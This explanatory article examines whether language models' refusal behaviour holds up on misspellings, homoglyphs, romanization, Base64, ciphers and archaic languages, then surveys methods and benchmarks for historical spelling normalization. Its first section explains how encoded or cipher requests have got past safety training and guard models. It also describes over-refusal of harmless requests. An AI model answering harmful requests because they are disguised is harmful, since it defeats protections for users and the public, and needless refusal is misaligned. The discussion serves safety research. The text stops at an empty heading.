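# Unusual Spellings, Scripts and Ciphers: How Far Language Models' Safety Behaviour Generalizes

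## What counts as an unusual spelling or script, and why might safety training miss it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers build in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up languages, facts, programming and a good deal that nobody set out to teach it. Further training makes it follow instructions. In safety training, developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for refusing them, so that it will not help with a burglary but will still help someone who has lost a key. Safety training is one part of alignment, which Lin, Mu and colleagues define in *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) as keeping an AI system's behaviour consistent with human values. They also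 describe a common side effect called over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless question because a word in it sounds dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a running program.

Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests, answers or both for harm, and block what it flags. The guard and the assistant's own safety training can fail separately. The guard may miss a harmful request that the assistant refuses, or flag one that the assistant would have answered.

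Most safety training uses requests in standard modern spelling. It is an open question whether a model that refuses such a request will still refuse it when it is misspelled or written in another script, a cipher or an archaic language. Understanding why this is uncertain requires knowing what a model receives when someone types a word.

### Letters, codes and tokens

Orthography means the conventions for writing a language, including its spelling and script. A variant is a nonstandard written form of a word, such as "capitall" for "capital". Normalization replaces variants with the standard form, by hand or automatically.

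Computers store text as numbers. Di Cristofaro (2025) explains in *Data interference* that a string of bits stands for a code point, the code point stands for an abstract character, and a font supplies the glyph, the shape on the screen. A computer can therefore treat two characters as different even when they look the same. For example, the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same in most fonts but have different code points. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs.

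A language model works on tokens rather than directly on characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary and often parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The algorithm splits a large collection of text into bytes, the eight-bit units of computer storage. It then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, merges it into a new piece, adds that piece to the vocabulary, and repeats the process. To cut up a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens.

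Common words thus end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. If the merges never produced a piece that fits, many tokenizers fall back on raw bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes this for Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Each Devanagari character takes three bytes, so a tokenizer trained on too little Devanagari text uses three tokens for every character. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models splits the Ukrainian letter ґ into two byte tokens, neither of which is a letter.

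Spelling therefore matters more to a model than to a person. *LiteToken* (2026) points out that an extra s in "assembly" turns one token into two, one of them the rare fragment "sembly". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures the effect for the tokenizers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama. At the same noise setting, edits to whole words changed the token sequence by 11 percent of its length, while edits to single characters changed it by 66 to 71 percent. The model has to learn from data that these different sequences are the same word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tries to make this easier by building spelling into the model's input.

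### What can change

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, and had native speakers rewrite easy questions as ordinary users might. The table shows the main kinds of change, applied to one of these questions, about the capital of Japan.

| What changes | The sentence | Letters and tokens | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
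| Nothing | The capital of Japan is Tokyo | Common words, mostly one token each | None needed |
| Letters: misspelling | The captial of Japan is Tokyo | Two letters swap places; the token for "capital" no longer fits | Guess from shape and context |
| Letters: historical spelling | The capitall of Japane is Tokyo | Most tokenizers cut "capit" + "all" and "Jap" + "ane" | Knowledge of older habits of spelling |
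| Letters: digits for letters | The c4pit4l of J4p4n is T0ky0 | Digits break the words into short pieces | Read each digit as the letter it resembles |
| Character codes: homoglyphs | The cаpital of Jаpan is Tokyo | Looks unchanged, but two letters are Cyrillic; the usual tokens no longer fit | A reader notices nothing; a program needs a table of look-alikes |
| Script: romanization | Riben de shoudu shi Dongjing | Chinese in Latin letters; none of the tokens for Chinese characters remain | Sound the words out and choose by context |
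| Symbol system: encoding | VGhlIGNhcGl0YWwgb2YgSmFwYW4gaXMgVG9reW8= | Base64; no English word is left | A fixed public rule |
| Symbol system: substitution cipher | Wkh fdslwdo ri Mdsdq lv Wrnbr | Every letter moves three places along the alphabet | The key |
| Language | 日本之都,東京也 | Classical Chinese; different words and grammar | Translation |

Tokenizers differ in how they split misspelled words. The XGLM tokenizer splits "capitall" into "capital" and "l", which keeps the familiar word intact. The GPT-2 tokenizer starts a new token wherever letters meet digits, so it splits "c4pit4l" into at least five. Invisible characters belong with homoglyphs because they leave the word looking normal. Most tokenizers keep a zero-width space inside "capital" as a separate token, though a couple remove it. A misspelling can also produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues asked for the number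 of days in a "weak", six of their fourteen models answered incorrectly, even though "weak" is an ordinary token.

The last column of the table, which covers whether the original text can be recovered, matters as much as the first. Base64, which rewrites every three bytes as four characters, loses no information, and neither does a substitution cipher for a reader who has the key. Misspelling and romanization can lose information. Without tone marks, the Pinyin syllable "shi" could stand for the Chinese word for "is", "ten" or "matter", among others, and the reader has to work out which from the rest of the sentence.

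Changing the language differs from the changes in all the other rows, which alter how the original words are written but keep them in order, so that undoing the change recovers the same sentence. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, define transliteration as a move to a different script that keeps the pronunciation, and treat translation as a separate operation. No letter-by-letter rule turns the classical Chinese sentence into the modern one. Classical Chinese uses 之 where modern Chinese has 的, and closes the statement with 也 where modern Chinese would use a verb for "is". Old English is as far from modern English. A writer of the time would have needed something like *heafodburg*, "head town", for "capital". Translators also have choices, so a sentence has many correct translations.

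A failure in an archaic language is harder to interpret. If a model stops refusing requests in Old English, the spelling may be the cause, or the model may have learned too little Old English to recognise what the request is about. There is no sharp border between an old spelling and a different language, because English changed gradually from the language of 900, which is foreign to most readers, to that of 1600, which they can read as English with variant spellings.

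### Habit, necessity and disguise

Many people write in these ways without trying to hide anything. Turkish speakers using an English keyboard type s for ş, and Farsi speakers write their language in Latin letters so often that the practice has a name, Finglish. Historians quote old documents in their original spelling. Programmers paste Base64 strings into assistants along with their error logs, and homoglyphs travel with text that people copy from one site to another, as Maddula (2026) notes in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. Di Cristofaro, who studied a year of Instagram posts by thirteen fashion brands, connects the styled look-alike letters of social media with the way brands use typefaces to build an identity. Farsi spelling needs invisible characters to control how letters join, and many emoji consist of several characters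 linked by an invisible joiner.

Other people choose an unusual form so that a filter won't recognise the words. Some want help with something harmful, while others want to get past a censor, which is also disguise but morally different.

The form of a message is only a weak hint about the writer's intent. Nobody uses a Caesar cipher (the shifted alphabet in the table) because of their keyboard, and hardly anyone romanizes a whole language just to fool a machine, but digits for letters, homoglyphs and Base64 could come from ordinary users or from people trying to evade safeguards. A system that treats odd spelling as a sign of bad intent will therefore mostly misjudge people who always write that way. The opposite mistake also affects ordinary users, because if refusal weakens in romanized Farsi, everyone who writes Finglish has weaker protection.

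### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation of why a model that refuses a request might not refuse it in a new written form. The paper attributes this to mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach. The argument has four premises.

1. Pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training.
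2. From that text the model gains the ability to read unusual written forms and to follow instructions in them.
3. Safety training contains few or no harmful requests in those forms.
4. Refusal that a model has learned on some forms does not automatically carry over to forms far outside them.

If all four hold for some form of writing, the model will understand a harmful request in that form and answer it much as if it had never had safety training. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* that conversation in cipher could get past GPT-4's safety training, and concluded that such training has to extend beyond natural language.

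Hardly anyone disputes the premise about the amount of data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and adds that safety training on limited data is prone to fitting the patterns of its own examples.

The premise that models can understand unusual text is true only of some forms and some models. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64 while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Zheng and colleagues gave models normally spelled text but split it into tokens in ways the tokenizer never would. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its performance with random splits and 90.8 percent with one token per character. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1 and 62.0 percent, respectively. Unfamiliar tokens evidently don't hinder a good model much, though we can infer little from this about ciphers, which also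 change the letters. In the small models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percent with homoglyphs and 60 percent with romanized Chinese. The hypothesis makes no prediction about romanized Chinese for a model that cannot read it.

Outsiders mostly have to guess what safety training contains, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish it. Wei and colleagues wrote only that it "likely" lacked anything as unnatural as Base64 instructions, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. That assumption can also stop being true if developers add such text to the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, applied mechanical rewritings, including Base64, homoglyphs and irregular spacing, to 210,396 of the model's training records in order to keep common disguises within the range of the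 training data. The aim was not to teach the model decoding in general, so a disguise left out of the training data could still get through. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a guard model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it, even if the assistant it protects can read the request. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

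The remaining premise, about carry-over, is the one the argument depends on most, and only experiments can settle it. The clearest evidence against it would be a model that reads a form well and refuses harmful requests in it as often as in standard spelling, despite never having met such requests in that form during safety training. The model would also have to answer harmless requests in the same form, since a model might refuse everything in strange letters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones and calls the difference the harm gap. A model that misreads the request and answers a different question is no evidence either way.

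Two other findings would count against the hypothesis. The first is an equally large drop in refusal for forms that safety training did cover, because then lack of coverage would not be the cause. The second is refusal that spreads, without further safety training, to forms that models learn to read. Wei and colleagues expected that as models learn to read more forms, there will be more forms to protect. In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places. If a later model reads ROT13 easily and refuses in it just as reliably, without any safety training on ciphers, the hypothesis is wrong about that case.

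In the same paper, Wei and colleagues offer a rival explanation, which they call competing objectives. A model fails because its training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both mechanisms and describes the reasons for particular failures as not yet well enough understood. The two are easy to confuse in experiments. A request in Base64 usually comes with an instruction to decode the text and follow it, so if the model complies, the instruction may have caused the failure rather than the encoding. A misspelled request needs no such instruction, so misspelling is a cleaner test of the first explanation than any cipher.

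## How do computers map historical spellings to modern ones?

A program needs rules or examples to turn "capitall" into "capital", which a modern reader does without effort. Linguists have been supplying these since at least 1980, mostly so that they can search and analyse old documents with software made for modern text. *A Large-Scale Comparison of Historical Text Normalization Systems* (Bollmann, 2019) surveys four decades of these attempts. They give some idea of how well a program can recover the modern word from an old spelling and how many examples it needs, which helps in judging whether a language model is likely to understand a request written in old spelling.

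### Five hundred ways to write "through"

Medieval English writers had no standard spelling. *An Introduction to Middle English* explains that scribes mostly wrote in their own dialect, sometimes mixed dialects when copying a text from elsewhere, and felt little of the pressure towards uniformity that writers feel today. Spelling also followed fashion. Scribes used to writing the French of the Norman court put "gh" where Old English had "h", so "niht" became "night".

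The *Linguistic Atlas of Late Mediaeval English* maps how spelling varied. Its compilers went through samples of writing with a questionnaire and recorded every form they found for each item on it. The online edition holds 1,084 of the resulting profiles, covering writing from about 1325 to 1450, according to *An electronic version of A Linguistic Atlas of Late Mediaeval English (eLALME)* (Alcorn, 2017). *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (Domingo and Casacuberta, 2025) cites some of the counts: 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and over 500 of "through".

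Ryuichi Hotta, a historian of English, keeps a separate collection of spellings of "through" on hellog's *spelling* page. It contained 516 spellings in January 2025. Of these, 212 begin with "th" and 188 with þ (thorn, an old letter for the same sound). Another 58 begin with "y", probably because thorn and y looked alike in many people's handwriting. The 516th, "þurrh", comes from the writer Orm, who doubled a consonant to show that the vowel before it was short. Hotta had seen this spelling many times before noticing that it was missing from the list.

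Some of this variation goes beyond spelling. Alcorn's guide separates pairs that differ only on paper ("miȝt" and "might") from pairs that also differ in sound ("haly" and "holy"), in grammatical ending ("-and" and "-yng") or in the word itself ("kirk" and "chirche"). Anyone who normalizes a text has to decide how far to go. *Manual and Semi-automatic Normalization of Historical Spelling*, by Bollmann, Dipper and colleagues, distinguishes normalization, which stays close to the original form, from modernization, which moves towards present usage. Most projects choose normalization. Under the guidelines used in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) for English of 1500 to 1650, "fallynge" becomes "falling", but "hath" stays "hath".

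### Word lists and letter rules

The simplest method is a lookup list. Someone normalizes part of a text by hand, and the program stores each old form with the modern form the annotator gave it most often. The program then replaces those old forms wherever they appear again and leaves all other forms unchanged, including old spellings that nobody has recorded. The method still does well because a few hundred common words make up much of any text. In Bollmann's tests, a list alone raised the share of correct words from 75 to 92 percent in English letters and from 18 to 75 percent in Hungarian religious texts.

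Letter-replacement rules can deal with new words. Domingo and Casacuberta quote a few lines from *Don Quixote* in which the hero's horse, Rocinante, complains, "No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado" (my master doesn't leave me a single mouthful). Another horse has just asked him about the "ceuada" (barley). The modern spellings are "deja", "un" and "cebada", which suggest three rules: x becomes j, v becomes u, and u becomes b.

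Applied everywhere, these rules would wreck the text. Five different words in the passage contain a u: "porque", "nunca", "pues", "qué" and "ceuada". Only the last should change, and the rule would turn "nunca" into "nbnca". The remedy is to add context to each rule:

- v becomes u at the start of a word before a consonant. This changes "vn" and spares "vida" (life).
- u becomes b between two vowels. This changes "ceuada" and spares the other four words.
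- x becomes j between two vowels. This changes "dexa".

Even so, the rules can produce wrong spellings. The x in "examen" (examination) stands between the same two vowels as the x in "dexa", but modern Spanish keeps it. The u in "lleuar" (to carry) stands between the same vowels as the u in "ceuada", but the modern word is "llevar", with a v. The neighbouring letters are not enough to decide these cases, so the program also needs to know which words exist.

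In the 1980s linguists wrote rules by hand for converting old spellings to modern ones, one language at a time, starting with Old Icelandic and older German. Bollmann, Petran and Dipper had a program learn the rules instead. They lined up two versions of Luther's Bible, one in the old spelling and one in the new, recorded each letter change along with the letters around it, and gave frequent changes more weight. On Luther's own writing, 65 percent of the words already matched the modern form. The rules raised this to 91 percent, and a word list added two more points. On more varied texts from roughly the same period, the method got only 43 percent right, so rules learned from one writer's spelling evidently do not work well on other texts.

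VARD, a widely used tool for English, combines word lists with letter rules that suggest several modern spellings, and the user picks one. Because the user checks the suggestions, the rules can produce more of them than needed. VARD can also run without a user. *Spelling normalisation of Late Modern English* reports that a rule-based system of this kind reached up to 94 percent precision at 74 percent recall, meaning that up to 94 percent of its changes were right but it missed about a quarter of the words that needed changing.

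### Distance and probability

Another way to use a dictionary is to look for the modern word that most resembles the old one. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single letters that turns one word into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of the old word s and the first j letters of the modern word t, then D(i, j) is the smallest of

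- D(i−1, j) plus the cost of deleting the i-th letter of s,
- D(i, j−1) plus the cost of inserting the j-th letter of t,
- D(i−1, j−1) plus the cost of replacing the one letter with the other, which is zero if they are the same.

The last cell of the grid holds the distance between the whole words. If every edit counts as 1, this distance is too crude for short words. "Vn" is one edit away from "un", but also from "en" (in), "van" (they go) and "ven" (they see). Weighted edit distance gives common changes lower weights. If replacing v with u counts as 0.1 and the other edits still count as 1, "un" is the closest match. A program can learn the weights from pairs of old and modern words.

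Norma is a tool that combines these methods. Bollmann developed it for German, but it works for any language with training data. It uses a word list first, then learned letter rules and a learned edit distance. The edit distance requires a list of acceptable modern words, which Bollmann took from the Bible, the proceedings of the European Parliament and the training data in the 2019 comparison. It cannot produce a rare name or technical term that appears in none of these sources.

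Edit distance has a more basic weakness, which is that it takes no account of how common a word is. The noisy-channel model does. It treats the old spelling as a modern word that has passed through a distorting channel, and asks which modern word most probably went in. By Bayes' rule,

p(t | s) = p(s | t) × p(t) / p(s)

The program looks for the t with the largest p(t | s). The old spelling s is the same for every candidate, so p(s) doesn't affect the choice, and the program can pick the t with the largest p(s | t) × p(t). The factor p(s | t) is the chance that a writer who meant t would spell it s. The factor p(t) is the chance of t appearing in modern text, which the program can estimate from any large collection of such text, without historical examples.

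An example with invented numbers shows how the two probabilities combine. Suppose that one Spanish word in 100 is "un" and one in 40 is "en", and that old printers set "un" as "vn" three times in ten but set "en" as "vn" only once in 100,000, by accident. Then, as readings of "vn", "un" scores 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 and "en" scores 0.00001 × 0.025 = 0.00000025. "Un" scores 12,000 times higher, even though "en" is the more common word. For "ceuada", the difference comes from p(t). A printer might use u for b or for v, so "cebada" and "cevada" explain the printed form about equally well, but modern Spanish has no word "cevada", so its p(t) is close to zero. The same reasoning gives "llevar" for "lleuar". A rule based on neighbouring vowels could not get both words right, because the u stands between e and a in each.

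### Translating one letter at a time

Around 2013, researchers began to treat normalization as translation. An ordinary translation program turns a sequence of Spanish words into English words. Given letters instead of words, it can turn c-e-u-a-d-a into c-e-b-a-d-a.

Character-level statistical translation extends the noisy-channel idea from single letters to chunks. The program aligns the letters in each training pair and records which chunks correspond, such as "eua" and "eba", and how often. It also builds a language model that estimates how likely each letter is given the ones before it. Domingo and Casacuberta's version uses runs of five letters. For a new word, the program assembles candidates from the chunks and scores each with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the chunk and letter probabilities. It sets the weights by testing them on held-out pairs. cSMTiser, a freely available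 tool, implements the whole procedure. Because this method builds words from chunks, it can produce a correct modern word that is in no dictionary, unlike a distance measure.

Neural translation replaces the table of chunks with a network. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the letters of the old word into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the modern word one letter at a time, and each choice depends on the old word and on the letters already written:

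p(t | s) = p(t₁ | s) × p(t₂ | t₁, s) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, s) × …

The network can learn to use the entire word, so nobody has to specify how much context matters. It could in principle learn that x stays in "examen" and changes in "dexa". But it has to learn everything from the training pairs, which are scarce for historical texts.

Nearly all of these systems process each word separately. When an old spelling has two modern equivalents, such as "ther" for "their" or "there", the best they can do is choose the more common one.

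### Bollmann's comparison

Papers published by 2019 disagreed about whether neural translation, statistical translation or a tool made for one language worked best, and they had tested on different texts with different measures. Bollmann ran Norma, cSMTiser and two neural systems on the same ten datasets in eight languages, training each system separately on each dataset. One neural system had a single layer and pooled the output of five trained copies, while the other was deeper. Bollmann lowercased all text and removed punctuation, because old punctuation is erratic and the systems could not handle it without seeing the surrounding words.

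The table gives the percentage of words that each method converted to the correct modern spelling. For cSMTiser, it shows the better of two versions, one of which had extra modern text for its language model. For neural translation, it shows the better of the two systems.

| Texts | Training words | Left unchanged | Norma | cSMTiser | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, religious, 14th–16th c. | 234,000 | 30.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
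| German, scientific, 1482–1652 | 42,000 | 44.4 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| English letters, 1386–1698 | 148,000 | 75.3 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Spanish letters, 15th–19th c. | 97,000 | 73.4 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Hungarian, religious, 1440–1541 | 134,000 | 17.5 | 86.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Icelandic, religious, 15th c. | 50,000 | 47.6 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| Portuguese letters, 15th–19th c. | 223,000 | 65.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
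| Slovene, 1750–1840s | 50,000 | 40.7 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| Slovene, 1840s–1899 | 161,000 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Swedish, 1527–1812 | 24,000 | 58.6 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 90.4 |

The column for unchanged text shows the share of words that already had their modern spelling, which is the score a program would get by changing nothing. This was 75.3 percent in the English letters and 17.5 percent in Hungarian. cSMTiser reached similar accuracies, 95 percent in English and 92 percent in Hungarian, but it had to correct far more words in Hungarian. It removed about four-fifths of the mismatches in English and nine-tenths in Hungarian. The two Slovene rows differ so much mainly because Slovenes changed their alphabet in the 1840s.

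Statistical and neural translation performed similarly overall. The statistical system, cSMTiser, was significantly better on four datasets, a neural system was significantly better on one (the religious German texts), and the differences on the other five could be due to chance. Norma usually came last of the three, though seldom by much. On the later Slovene texts, its word list alone scored 93.9, compared with 91.4 for the full tool, presumably because the rules and the distance measure changed words that were already correct.

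Few projects can normalize 100,000 words by hand, so Bollmann also trained the systems on smaller samples, from 100 to 50,000 words. Results from a small sample depend on which words it happens to contain, so each reported result is an average over up to ten samples of the same size. With 100 words of training, Norma raised accuracy on the development texts from 75.5 to more than 83 percent in English and from 17.8 to around 50 percent in Hungarian. So small a sample can help this much because a hundred words of running text include many of the most common words in the language, and a few spelling habits recur in almost every line.

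Norma performed best with very little training data. cSMTiser usually overtook it at between 500 and 1,000 words, and the neural systems needed even more. Their accuracy also rose faster as data was added, and Bollmann thought they might perform best with enough of it, but no larger datasets were available to test this. Bollmann recommended using the plain word list for any word that occurred in training and, for other words, Norma with fewer than 500 training words and cSMTiser otherwise.

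### What large language models have added

A large language model's pretraining probably included a fair amount of old text, so the model should need few or no examples to modernize spellings. Some researchers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on pairs of old and modern text. Others only give a chatbot instructions.

Fine-tuning has given mixed results. Domingo and Casacuberta fine-tuned two multilingual models, mT5 and mBART, and compared them with character-level statistical translation and a neural network trained from scratch. They measured the character error rate, roughly the share of letters that someone would still have to change. For *Don Quixote*, with 48,000 training sentences, the rate fell from 7.9 percent in the original to 1.7 with either language model and 2.5 with statistical translation, but the differences between the systems were not statistically significant.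 For Cervantes's plays, the rate was 1.3 percent with statistical translation, 4.8 with mT5 and 5.8 with mBART. For 18th-century Slovene, with only 3,600 training sentences, statistical translation cut the rate from 21.7 to 2.4 percent. mBART cut it to 9.8, but mT5 raised it to 48.9. Domingo and Casacuberta concluded that statistical translation, by then an old technology, was still the most suitable.

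Bracke fine-tuned ByT5, a model that processes text byte by byte rather than in tokens that span several letters, to modernize German spelling. The resulting system, Transnormer, got 98.93 percent of words right in texts from 1780 to 1901. Leaving the text unchanged scored 79.59 percent, and replacing obsolete characters with their modern equivalents scored 93.91 percent, so most of the improvement did not require machine learning.

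*Historical German Text Normalization Using Type- and Token-Based Language Modeling* (Ehrmanntraut, 2024) proposes a system for German literary texts from about 1700 to 1900. A network trained on paired old and modern texts generates possible modern forms for each word in isolation, and a language model then estimates how well each form fits the sentence. The system combines the two models' probabilities, much as the noisy-channel model does, except that p(t) depends on the whole sentence. It learns, for instance, that "ss" becomes "ß" in "stossen" (to push) but not in "Risse" (cracks).

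Some language models can modernize historical spellings accurately from instructions alone, with no training for the task. Tichý and colleagues tested models on 15 excerpts of about 500 words each, ranging from plays and sermons to private letters, which Titlbachová (2025), in *Normalization of non-standardized varieties of Early English using AI language models*, had normalized by hand. They gave each model one word at a time with its context, its source and a set of rules. Most models got more than 97 percent of the 7,489 words right. The best, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached 97.98 percent, which leaves about 150 errors. Leaving every word unchanged would have scored 74.1 percent. Some of the remaining errors had little to do with reading, such as changing "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter" when the rules said to leave proper names alone. One model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 32 percent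 because it kept answering with labels such as "no_change" instead of the word itself.

The prompted language models seem to do better than cSMTiser, which scored 95.2 percent on English letters, where the unchanged text scored about the same as in the newer data. But the texts differ, as does the treatment of capitals and punctuation, and nobody ran cSMTiser on the newer data. The models' pretraining data may also have included modern editions of some of these works. Tichý and colleagues mention a figure of 46 percent for an earlier neural system, but the comparison isn't fair because that figure covers only the hard words left after existing tools had dealt with the rest. Titlbachová's thesis offers a fairer comparison, in which language models had a relative error rate of 0.62 to 1.87, against 5.26 for texts that MorphAdorner and human editors had standardized together. So the prompted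 models are probably more accurate for Early Modern English, and they are more convenient because they need no hand-made training pairs. They can also be far more expensive. Across all nine tasks in the benchmark, the price of a single answer ranged from $0.00002 to $0.28, and a long book has more than 100,000 words.

For the safety question, accuracy matters more than price. A model that can correctly modernize 98% of words has little trouble reading English from around 1600. If it answers a harmful request in that spelling but would refuse the same request in modern spelling, it is unlikely to have done so because it failed to understand the words.

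That inference depends on the language. People spell Tashlhiyt, a Berber language of Morocco, in many ways. In *DATASHI* (2026), the best model without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, standardized these spellings with a word error rate of 37.8 percent. A few examples in the prompt helped every model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had an error rate of 43.1 percent and GPT-5 one of 48.7 percent. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), which covers modern informal writing in Asian languages, also found that normalization was hard for prompted models. It used a small trained classifier to pick out the words that needed changing, then had the large model rewrite only those words, given eight examples.

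The old methods can also help check the new ones. In another test, Tichý and colleagues asked models for the dictionary form of words in Old English, a related but harder task. A program looked up each answer in a dictionary. If the answer wasn't there, the program used weighted edit distance to find up to 30 similar entries and prompted the model to try again. Accuracy rose in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. The checks corrected 2,715 wrong answers and made 220 correct answers wrong.

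## Where does automatic spelling normalization fail?

A program that corrects each word without using the words around it has to change every "ther" to the same word, whether the writer meant "their" or "there", so some of its corrections will be wrong however much training it has had.

### The ceiling on single words

Bollmann calculated how much accuracy this costs. Count how often each old spelling stands for each modern word in a text, and imagine a program that always picks the most frequent one. If "ther" occurs ten times, seven times for "their" and three times for "there", the program gets seven right, and no program without context can do better. Adding up these best cases over all spellings gives the ceiling:

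ceiling = Σₛ maxₜ n(s, t) / N

Here n(s, t) is the number of times the old spelling s stands for the modern word t, and N is the number of words in the text.

The ceiling was 98.6 percent for the English letters, 93.5 percent for the Icelandic texts, and between 94.6 and 99.0 percent for the other eight datasets. These figures are slightly too high because a spelling that occurs only once in the test text counts as unambiguous even if it could have meant something else, and the Icelandic test text has only about 6,000 words.

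Ambiguity explains much of the apparently poor performance in Icelandic. The best system got 12.7 percent of words wrong, but any method that reads each word in isolation would get at least 6.5 percent wrong. In English, the best system got 4.8 percent wrong, and such a method would get at least 1.4 percent wrong.

Using the whole sentence as context should help, but how much depends on the text. Old German "wehrt", for example, can be modern "wehrt" (fends off) or "wert" (worth). Such cases are rare in the German literature of 1700 to 1900 that Ehrmanntraut studied, where normalizing each word alone could reach at most 99.55 percent accuracy. Adding a language model that scores the whole sentence raised accuracy from 99.11 to 99.19 percent, or eight more correct words in 10,000. For words that had not occurred in training, the gain was larger, from 89.8 to 91.7 percent. Context seems to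 have helped mostly with these unfamiliar words, where the program has several plausible candidates and little other information for choosing between them. Context can also reduce manual work. *Semi-supervised Contextual Historical Text Normalization* (Makarov and Clematide, 2020) combined a simple spelling model with a language model of modern text, and often needed fewer hand-normalized words to reach the same accuracy.

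Some abbreviations are ambiguous even in context. Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026) worked with heavily abbreviated manuscripts in *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*. Old French "mlt" is short for "molt" or "moult", two spellings of the word for "much", and if a scribe wrote both in full elsewhere in the same text, nobody can say which one the abbreviation stands for. "S. Parisiensis" in a Latin charter might be Stephanus of Paris or Severinus of Paris. Other abbreviations are easy for a person who understands the subject but not for a program. Clérice and colleagues mention an earlier system that expanded "dia" to "diaconus" (deacon) where the text meant "diabolus" (devil).

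The answer key also limits how accurately normalization can be scored. Tichý and colleagues note that "Gayle" could become either "gaol" or "jail", and that their key replaces "oft" with "often", although "oft" has its own dictionary entry. Ehrmanntraut found that the modern editions used as the key were inconsistent with each other. When a model scores 98 percent, the remaining 2 percent therefore includes some reasonable answers that differ from an editor's choice.

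### Words that were not in the training data

A word list fails on words that are not in it. The table shows Bollmann's results for six of the ten datasets, split into words that occurred in the training data ("seen") and words that did not. Figures are percentages of words normalized to the correct modern spelling.

| Texts | Seen words, word list | Unseen words, word list | Unseen words, best learned system |
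|---|---|---|---|
| German, religious | 92.4 | 3.9 | 65.1 |
| English letters | 97.5 | 30.4 | 71.8 |
| Spanish letters | 96.6 | 46.7 | 80.2 |
| Hungarian, religious | 96.8 | 3.3 | 76.9 |
| Icelandic, religious | 89.5 | 29.4 | 71.0 |
| Slovene, 1840s–1899 | 98.2 | 68.1 | 83.6 |

The list leaves unseen words as they are, so the middle column shows the share of those words that already had their modern spelling. In the medieval German texts, the share was about one in 25. The learned systems do far better because they can apply spelling patterns from other words, but even the best got about a third of the unseen German words wrong.

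*Evaluating historical text normalization systems* (Robertson and Goldwater, 2018) reports that 8.6 percent of the English words and 24.1 percent of the Hungarian words in the held-out parts of its datasets had not occurred in training. Common words like "the" and "their" turn up in any sample, so the unseen words are mostly names, technical terms and words particular to the subject. Readers need these words most, and so would a safety filter that has to identify what a request is about.

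Robertson and Goldwater argue that a single accuracy figure for all words hides poor performance on words not seen in training and can lead people to choose the wrong system. In their example, which uses invented numbers, 80 of every 100 words in a new text occurred in training. The word list gets 90 percent of these right and 50 percent of the other 20, for a total of 82. System A gets 80 percent of the seen words and 70 percent of the unseen words right, for a total of 78. System B gets 70 and 90 percent, for a total of 74. Although B has the lowest total, the best policy is to use the word list for seen words and B for unseen ones, which gets 90 right.

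They therefore advise using learned models only on unseen words, and their English results support this. On seen words, the word list was right 96.9 percent of the time, against 93.7 and 96.6 percent for two neural networks. On unseen words, the list scored 30.5 percent and the networks 46.9 and 52.4 percent. The networks presumably do worse on seen words because they sometimes apply general spelling habits to a word whose correct form was in their training data.

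Bollmann tested the policy on all ten datasets. It beat the best purely learned system on nine of them, and the improvement was statistically significant on five. The gains were small because the newer learned systems were already almost as good as the list on seen words. The best English result rose only from 95.2 to 95.5 percent.

More training data helps only up to a point. It leaves fewer words unseen, but those that remain are rarer and probably harder. Robertson and Goldwater found that as they added training data, the word list's score on unseen words fell, while the networks' scores held steady or improved.

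### How wrong is a wrong word?

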